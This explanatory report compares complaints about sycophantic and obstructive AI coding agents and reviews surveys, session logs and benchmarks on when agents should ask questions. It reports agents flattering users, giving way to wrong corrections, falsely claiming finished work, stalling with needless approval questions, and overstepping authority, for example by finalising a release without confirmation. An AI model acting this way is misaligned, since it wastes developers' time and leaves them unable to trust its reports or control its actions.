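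OpenAI says the feedback shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which have improved personalities and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, so anyone who had moved to it from GPT-4o soon had to move again. In the announcement about GPT-4o, the company also promised to reduce unnecessary refusals and "overly cautious or preachy responses", so it was trying to make its models both warmer and less obstructive.

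### Agreeable coding agents in 2026

By 2026, developers often mentioned agreeableness while complaining about something else. Laurenzo objected to false claims of finished work, and LatencyKills objected to Claude's broken promises to follow a stop hook. In both cases, the agent told the developer what they wanted to hear, which made it harder to see that it was withholding work.

A false report of success isn't necessarily sycophancy. An agent might claim that all twelve files use the new name because it lost track of one or never ran the tests. It would make the same claim to a user who wanted bad news. Someone who reads only the final message can't tell whether sycophancy or a mistake caused the false report.

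An undated blog post by AlgoCademy stretches the term further by calling Claude Code "sycophantic toward its own prior attempts". By this account, when Claude couldn't find the cause of a problem, it defended its earlier explanation instead of saying it hadn't found the cause. This is closer to stubbornness than to flattery, and the post is weak evidence of how often it happens. Its useful point is that Claude gave wrong explanations in the same confident tone as right ones, so developers can't rely on the agent sounding unsure when it is wrong.

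Giving way to a wrong correction is a different problem because the user supplies the error. Suppose the agent has found a configuration file that refers to getUser by name, and the developer insists that the file is unused. If the agent agrees and leaves the file unchanged, the tests may still pass, and the program may not fail until it next loads that file. The complaint about Opus 4.7's agreeableness and Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.8 dropped some correct technical claims under pressure suggest that this risk remained in 2026, but neither shows how often it leads to broken code.

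### The two kinds of complaint compared

| | Agreeable models | Obstructive models |
|---|---|---|
| How soon the user notices | Immediately for a stock phrase, but perhaps never for a wrong agreement | Usually when the turn ends or the user returns to the computer |
| What it costs | Mostly errors later | Mostly time now |
| Who complains | ChatGPT users, AI experts and developers | Mainly developers who use agents for work |
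| What evidence they bring | Quoted replies, anecdotes and yoavf's tally | Forum posts, copied messages and benvanik's logs |
| How quickly vendors respond | Four days to begin withdrawing the GPT-4o update, but months for "You're absolutely right" | About five weeks to restore Claude Code's default effort, and over a year of advice about OpenAI's needless offers |
| What remedy users request | A neutral tone and honest disagreement | Finished work, with questions only when necessary |

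The #keep4o protesters were defending an agreeable model and mainly asked to keep using it, so their protest fits neither category. Their request resembles the one developers made in July 2026, when they asked Anthropic to make the question timer optional. Both groups objected to losing control without warning, though the protesters missed a warm model and the developers missed an agent that waited for an answer.

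Stalling and agreeing too readily overlap in severity more than the table suggests. A stall can lose a developer a night of work, which is worse than an hour spent fixing a bug, and "You're absolutely right" does almost no harm if the user is right. But a developer can usually end a stall by typing "yes", whereas a mistake the assistant agreed with may have affected other code by the time anyone finds it.

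Vendors respond faster when they can undo a single change. Whether the complaint is about an agreeable model or an obstructive one makes no clear difference. OpenAI returned to the old GPT-4o within days and put the model back in its menu within a week. Anthropic changed the question timer in two days and removed its instruction to keep messages short in four. Faults with no obvious change to undo took longer to fix. The Claude Code bug that discarded earlier reasoning lasted about two weeks, partly because two unrelated experiments made it hard for Anthropic to reproduce. Habits learned in training are even harder to remove, which may be why the stock phrase and the trailing offers persisted.

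*Is AI Picking a Fight with Me?* (Lee, 2026) relays another version of the overcorrection claim, from BitTorrent creator Bram Cohen, who suggested that a clumsy attempt to make Claude less sycophantic had made it combative. Cohen doesn't work on the model, so this is a guess. But GPT-4o's public history follows a similar pattern. Users complained of flattery in April, a colder model replaced GPT-4o in August, and OpenAI then worked on making GPT-4o's successors warmer.

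### Whether users mind obstruction more than flattery

The available figures don't establish whether users mind obstruction more than agreeableness. Laurenzo's issue drew more than 2,200 reactions on GitHub, and the report about "You're absolutely right" got 773 points on Hacker News, but these numbers count different things on different sites. The GitHub total also includes people who were angry about false claims of finished work, not just obstruction. The number of posts is also a poor measure, because by that standard #keep4o would show that losing a warm model was worse than either problem.

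A bigger problem is that users can complain only about what they notice. The number of complaints depends on how often something goes wrong, how often users notice, and how often those who notice post about it. Suppose that in 1,000 tasks an agent stalls ten times and wrongly agrees with the user 50 times. Users notice all ten stalls but only five of the wrong agreements. If they post about one in five of the failures they notice, they will write two posts about stalling and one about agreement.

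In a hypothetical case where 10 stalls waste five minutes each and 50 wrong agreements waste half an hour each, the stalls waste 50 minutes in total and the agreements waste 25 hours. Stalls could still attract twice as many complaints, despite being less common and less harmful.

Some evidence supports the argument that agreeable faults draw fewer complaints because they are harder to notice. OpenAI's evaluations and A/B test failed to flag the flattering GPT-4o, even though users were supposed to be judging it. The Claude Code bug report was about a phrase that anyone can spot, while the more dangerous fault of agreeing with a wrong correction came up only in the discussion. Obstructive faults also vary in visibility, since a placeholder is much harder to spot than "Shall I go ahead?" So the number of complaints about a fault may depend as much on how visible it is as on whether it is agreeable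 or obstructive.

Complaint counts can't settle which fault is worse, because users don't always notice flattery. But even if they did, they might mind it less than obstruction. Some people see the flattery and ignore it, and others enjoy it. A stall is also a more obvious failure, because the user asked for something and didn't get it. Obstruction may well annoy people more when they notice both, but annoyance is a poor measure of damage, since the most harmful cases of agreement are the ones nobody has noticed yet.

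### Check-in questions that seek approval

Agreeable and obstructive behaviour can overlap. An agent that asks "Shall I go ahead?" after receiving an instruction is requesting approval the user has already given. The question is deferential, like flattery, and it also protects the agent from criticism, because the user will have agreed to whatever happens next.

Training could plausibly encourage both flattery and trailing offers. A person who rates a single reply may like a compliment or a courteous question, and doesn't have to wait for the work or deal with a bug later. But OpenAI connected its thumbs ratings only to sycophancy, not to trailing offers, so this explanation is speculative. Users sometimes treat the two habits as related. In the thread copied by frontpage, a commenter responded to complaints about flattery by adding that GPT-5 ended every response with "If you'd like" or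 "If you want", even after instructions not to.

Agreeableness can also make a legitimate question less useful. For example, an agent might find two unrelated functions called getUser and ask which one to rename, and the developer might misremember the code and pick the wrong one. If the agent has read enough of the code to recognize the mistake, it should object. If it praises the choice and starts editing, the developer has been interrupted and still gets the wrong result.

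An agent that objects can also feel obstructive. One commenter in the same thread said that some open models, such as Kimi K2, were better at pushing back, but found them a bit annoying when they didn't immediately follow instructions. A good objection and a needless one look much the same at first because both hold up the work, so the developer has to check the code to find out whether the agent prevented a mistake or only caused a delay.

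## What surveys and experiments say about tolerance for questions and unfinished work

Forum posts can't show how common a complaint is. In 2026 several research teams used other methods. One asked developers what they want from their agents, others examined recorded sessions, and two ran experiments in which a language model played the user. The method matters because people may say they want an agent to ask and still resent the question when it comes, and experiments with simulated users don't measure that resentment.

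### When a question is worth the delay

A question interrupts the developer but can prevent a wrong guess that they would have to fix later. Wu and colleagues, who surveyed 203 developers, cite a 1999 paper by Eric Horvitz for this trade-off. One way to quantify it is to multiply the chance of a wrong guess by the time needed to fix it. If the result is longer than the delay caused by asking, the agent should ask.

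Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of guessing wrong, and a wrong guess would take 30 minutes to fix. Guessing then adds an average of three minutes of rework, so the agent should ask a user who replies within one minute, but not one who will be away for two hours. If a wrong guess would take 50 hours to fix, the average rises to five hours, and the agent should wait even for the user who is away. At the same 10% chance of error, a two-hour wait saves time on average only when a wrong guess would take more than 20 hours to fix.

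The same calculation suggests why check-in questions annoy people. A developer who has asked for a rename in twelve files will almost certainly answer "yes" to "Shall I go ahead?" Going ahead without asking risks almost no rework, so even a one-minute delay wastes time. But if the project contains two unrelated functions called getUser, the agent may have a 50% chance of picking the wrong one. If fixing that mistake would take ten minutes, asking which function the developer meant saves time on average as long as it causes a delay of less than five minutes.

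The rule is rough because it counts all time equally. A job that sits idle overnight may not delay anyone if nobody needs it before noon, while a one-minute question can take up much more than a minute of a developer's time if it breaks their concentration. Some mistakes also can't be fixed by rework, such as losing data that has no backup. The rule also depends on the agent knowing how likely it is to be wrong.

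### What developers say they want

Wu and colleagues recruited developers in August and September 2026 through social media and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. They kept 203 of 583 submissions. Most of the rejected submissions came through social media and referrals and took less than 13 minutes, which suggested careless or fraudulent answers. Of the remaining developers, 79.2% used Claude Code and about half used agents every day.

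Most of the developers surveyed wanted agents to ask some questions. When asked where an agent should pause and check in, 65% chose changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% chose ambiguous instructions. Experience seems to influence this preference. Among developers who had stepped in because an agent misunderstood a task, 66% wanted it to pause over ambiguous instructions, compared with 40% of the others.

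They mostly stepped in because the work had gone in the wrong direction. The agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than requested (51%). Only 34% mentioned risky or destructive commands.

A single default for how often an agent asks questions is unlikely to satisfy all developers, even those doing the same kind of work. Wu and colleagues asked how much independence developers gave their agents in 11 activities, from planning to documentation. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation and differences between activities only 2.1%, with the rest unexplained. For testing, 53% gave the agent a lot of independence, while 12% supervised it closely.

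In the same survey, 41% of respondents said they often encountered agents that claimed to be done when parts were missing or broken, and 39% had often reached a usage limit before a task was complete. Dealing with uncertainty about whether output was correct and complete was very or extremely demanding for 57%. False claims of completion could contribute to that uncertainty. If an agent stops after four of twelve files and says so, the developer only has to send a short reply, but if it falsely reports that all twelve are done, the developer has reason to check its next report too, even if that one is true.

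Developers who met such problems more often were less likely to think agents were worth the money. This held for 11 of the 12 problems in Wu and colleagues' survey. How often developers did supervision tasks, such as monitoring an agent while doing something else, showed the same pattern for only one of the ten tasks surveyed. This is weak evidence that developers will put up with supervising an agent if its work is good. Their answers to an open question about what would make them give agents more independence are consistent with this. Of 175 usable answers, 66% mentioned more reliable work, while 35% mentioned agents whose actions are easier to see, a category that includes asking instead of guessing.

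In their survey, Wu and colleagues report no figure for how often agents asked needless questions, but they found that developers who were more burdened by approval requests and other interruptions were more likely to admit approving code they didn't fully understand. The correlation is weak (0.224), and either could cause the other, or a heavy workload could cause both.

These answers are self-reported and come only from people who still use agents. The sample leaves out anyone who gave up on agents because of constant questions or unfinished work, so it probably overstates developers' tolerance.

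### How often agents ask and users interrupt

Records of real sessions show what users did, though not always why, as with the 93% acceptance rate for Claude Code's approval prompts.

The largest study is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in public logs that developers had agreed to share.

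| | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | About 500,000 Claude Code sessions | The Claude Code sessions in a collection of almost 18,000 |
| Agent stops to ask | More often than users interrupt | 3.0–3.2% of turns |
| User interrupts | 5% of turns for new users, about 9% for experienced ones | 3.5–5.2% of turns |
| User objects after the turn | No figure | About 46% of prompts |

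The difference may come from how each team counted questions. Baumann and colleagues use the AskUserQuestion dialog as their example of an agent stopping, and they seem to have counted only uses of that dialog. If so, they left out questions in ordinary text, such as a turn that ends with "Shall I go ahead?" Anthropic had Claude read the sessions and work out why each turn had stopped, which should catch both kinds of question. The users and dates also differ, and between the two studies Anthropic may have changed how often the model asks.

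Anthropic's breakdown of why Claude stopped comes closest to counting check-in questions. Claude stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to gather diagnostic information or test results in 21%, to clarify a vague request in 13%, to ask for missing passwords or access in 12%, and to get approval or confirmation before acting in 11%. Some of those requests must have been sensible, such as asking before a deletion, so the share of needless ones is unknown. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

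When users interrupted Claude, 32% did so to correct it or supply missing technical context, and 17% because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users interrupted more often than new ones, but they also let it take more actions without approval. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for trouble instead of checking each step. They may also give the agent harder tasks.

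The median turn in Anthropic's study lasted about 45 seconds, so most users were probably still at the keyboard when a question appeared. By the rule above, those questions did little harm. By January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns ran for about 45 minutes or more. A developer is more likely to have walked away during one of these turns, when a question does the most harm.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to sort the decisions in about 400,000 sessions into planning (what to do) and execution (how to do it). Users made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions. This split is a reasonable guide to which questions users would accept. For example, if a codebase has more than one `getUser` function, which one to rename is a planning question for the user, while the agent can decide the order in which to edit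 the files. However, the figures show who made each decision, and users may have wanted a different split.

The same study has one of the few measures of how often users give up. Anthropic looked at sessions that ran into trouble, such as errors or failed tests, and counted a session as abandoned if it failed without producing any code. Novices abandoned 19% of these sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. More experienced users may be more patient, or better at getting an agent working again.

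### Objections in recorded sessions

Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted or objected in response to about half of all turns. Even so, a model that rated the sessions gave 87.5% of them at least 50 out of 100 for success, and many of the objections were corrections on the way to a usable result. Developers evidently tolerate having to correct an agent often, at least in the sessions in the public collection. The worst sessions are missing from it, because a log was never included if the developer threw away all of the agent's work.

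Tang and colleagues, whose 16,118 episodes come partly from an earlier release of the same logs, assessed the harm from these problems. In 90.5% of episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, mostly when an agent overstepped its authority, for instance by finalising a release without confirmation. In terms of the rule, most wrong guesses do little harm, but a few do so much that the agent should have waited for an answer, however long it took. However, the severity labels, which a model assigned, matched those of human experts only 64% of the time, so the boundary between mild and serious cases is uncertain.

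Estimates of how often agents falsely report finished work depend on what is counted. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of developers said they often encountered such reports. In Tang and colleagues' data, 22.58% of recorded problems involved an agent misreporting its own work. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by Transluce, an AI research organisation, that found agents overselling their success in 1.8% of sessions. These figures can all be right because they are shares of different things. A developer who runs 50 sessions a week would encounter a fault that occurs in 1.8% of sessions about once a week, and might well call that often.

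Tang and colleagues also found that the number of problems per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while false reports made up a growing share of them. They suggest, but didn't test, that training may reward correct code more than honest reporting because tests can check code automatically.

Needless questions are hard to find in data of this kind. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users from recorded sessions, uses a model to judge whether a developer is pushing back. Its instructions classify answering the agent's question as normal cooperation, along with accepting the work. The Cursor user who typed "yes" to four requests for permission in a row would therefore not count as objecting. This definition makes sense for studying mistakes, but it means that a low rate of objections can't show that users are happy to answer questions.

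### Choosing questions that would change the code

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, tried to make agents ask only useful questions. Their method, also called CONTRA, works on a written request for a program:

1. A model lists possible questions, each with two plausible answers. It repeats this and merges duplicates until two rounds in a row produce nothing new, or it reaches a limit.
2. It discards questions that don't concern the program's required behaviour and those that the request already answers. To discard a question as answered, it must cite the text that settles it.
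3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume the first answer and three that assume the second, then runs all six on at least seven shared inputs.
4. It keeps the question if the two groups give different outputs on at least one input. An output counts only if at least two of the three programs in a group agree on it, which reduces the effect of a bug in one program.
5. It asks one question at a time, up to five, and uses each answer to decide whether any of the others still matter.

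When a developer asks for a function that looks up a user by name, it is worth asking whether the search should ignore capitalization, because the answer changes which user it finds. It isn't worth asking what to name an internal variable, because the name doesn't affect how the program behaves. A weakness of the method is that it would also discard questions about readability, which matters to some developers.

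Fang and colleagues tested CONTRA on 419 requests with missing details and 80 complete ones. The benchmark lists the questions that each incomplete request needs. Precision is the share of an agent's questions that match one on the list, and recall is the share of the listed questions that the agent asks. Across four commercial models, CONTRA averaged 45.42% precision and 38.01% recall, compared with 41.61% and 19.28% when the same models decided for themselves whether to ask.

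The comparison with full coding agents used a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, in every system.

| System | Precision | Recall | Complete requests on which it still asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONTRA | 19.05% | 20.73% | 5% |
| Claude Code | 20.86% | 6.26% | 5% |
| OpenHands | 14.34% | 8.42% | 32.5% |

Claude Code rarely interrupted the user when a request was complete, but it missed almost 94% of the questions it should have asked. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, interrupted far more often and found only slightly more of the needed questions. CONTRA found over three times as many as Claude Code, with similar precision. Anthropic designed Claude Code for its own models, so the result may be weak evidence of how it behaves with Claude.

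These agents mostly asked too few questions, although forum users complain that agents ask too many. The same agent can do both, asking "Shall I go ahead?" when the answer is obvious and then guessing, without asking, which users a search should return. Reducing the total number of questions would help with the first problem but might make the second worse.

Better questions improved the final programs only slightly. With GPT-5.5, 64.63% of programs passed the benchmark's tests under CONTRA, compared with 62.5% when the model decided for itself. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 57.32% and 56.1%. A gain of one or two percentage points may not justify several interruptions when the program is short and easy to correct.

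Fang and colleagues built a Claude Code plugin that doesn't interrupt the developer. It reviews the finished change and lists the decisions that the developer may want to confirm. In 40 small tasks, a separate review of the code found that the agent's own report had left out 116 of 262 decisions. Reviewing decisions afterwards suits choices that are easy to reverse, because the developer can look at them all at once.

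Researchers in this area still mostly assume that excessive questions burden developers. Fang and colleagues cite two papers on this point. By their account, Zhang and Choi's *Clarify When Necessary* (2025) estimates the value of a question from simulated user intentions, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues' *Asking What Matters* (2026) trains models to ask relevant questions that a user can answer. Both papers are about choosing better questions, and neither measures how much of a real developer's time or patience a question uses. Fang and colleagues leave the effect on developers' effort to future work.

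### Asking before the work starts

Questions made a much bigger difference in a test with larger jobs. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks built from software projects on the freelance site Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request and can question a model that plays the client and has the full requirements. Another model checks each reply before the agent receives it. The agent then builds the software without further help, and succeeds only if the result passes every test.

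Li and colleagues varied how much two of the models could learn about the requirements, and when. The table shows the share of tasks the models completed.

| Model | No questions | Questions while coding | Questions before coding | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 26% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 13% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions first raised Luna's success rate by 43 percentage points and Flash's by 34. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models in the main test, still completed only 67% of tasks after asking, partly because the agents stopped asking too soon. Although they could ask unlimited questions, they ended the conversation with an average of only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements fully disclosed, depending on the model.

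The gains are much larger than in CONTRA's test, partly because the requests left out much more. The tests depend on some missing details that an agent can't work out, such as how to start the program and how to format its output. Li and colleagues also chose projects with gaps and told the agents to ask about critical details. The results therefore show how much questions help when a request is badly incomplete, but they don't apply to a developer who has already given clear instructions.

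The simulated client also makes questions seem less burdensome than they are. It is always available and never loses patience, so a poor question has almost no consequences for the agent. A real client may also misremember the requirements. Even the simulated client, which had access to the requirements, gave a wrong first answer to about 300 of 4,418 questions before the checking model intervened.

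The advantage of asking first is harder to explain. Li and colleagues suggest that when an agent keeps learning new requirements while it codes, it may confuse them with its earlier assumptions. This is plausible but untested, and both models compared were among the weaker ones in the study. If stronger models have the same trouble, that would be a drawback of the asynchronous question tool that OpenAI recommends.

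Asking early also makes sense under the cost rule, whatever the reason for the result. Just after sending a request, the developer is probably still at the keyboard and can answer in a minute. The same question at two in the morning may hold up the work for six hours. In the original Upwork conversations with real clients, an average of 69.2% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the exchange. An agent can't foresee every problem, but it could look for ones like the second getUser while the developer is still awake.
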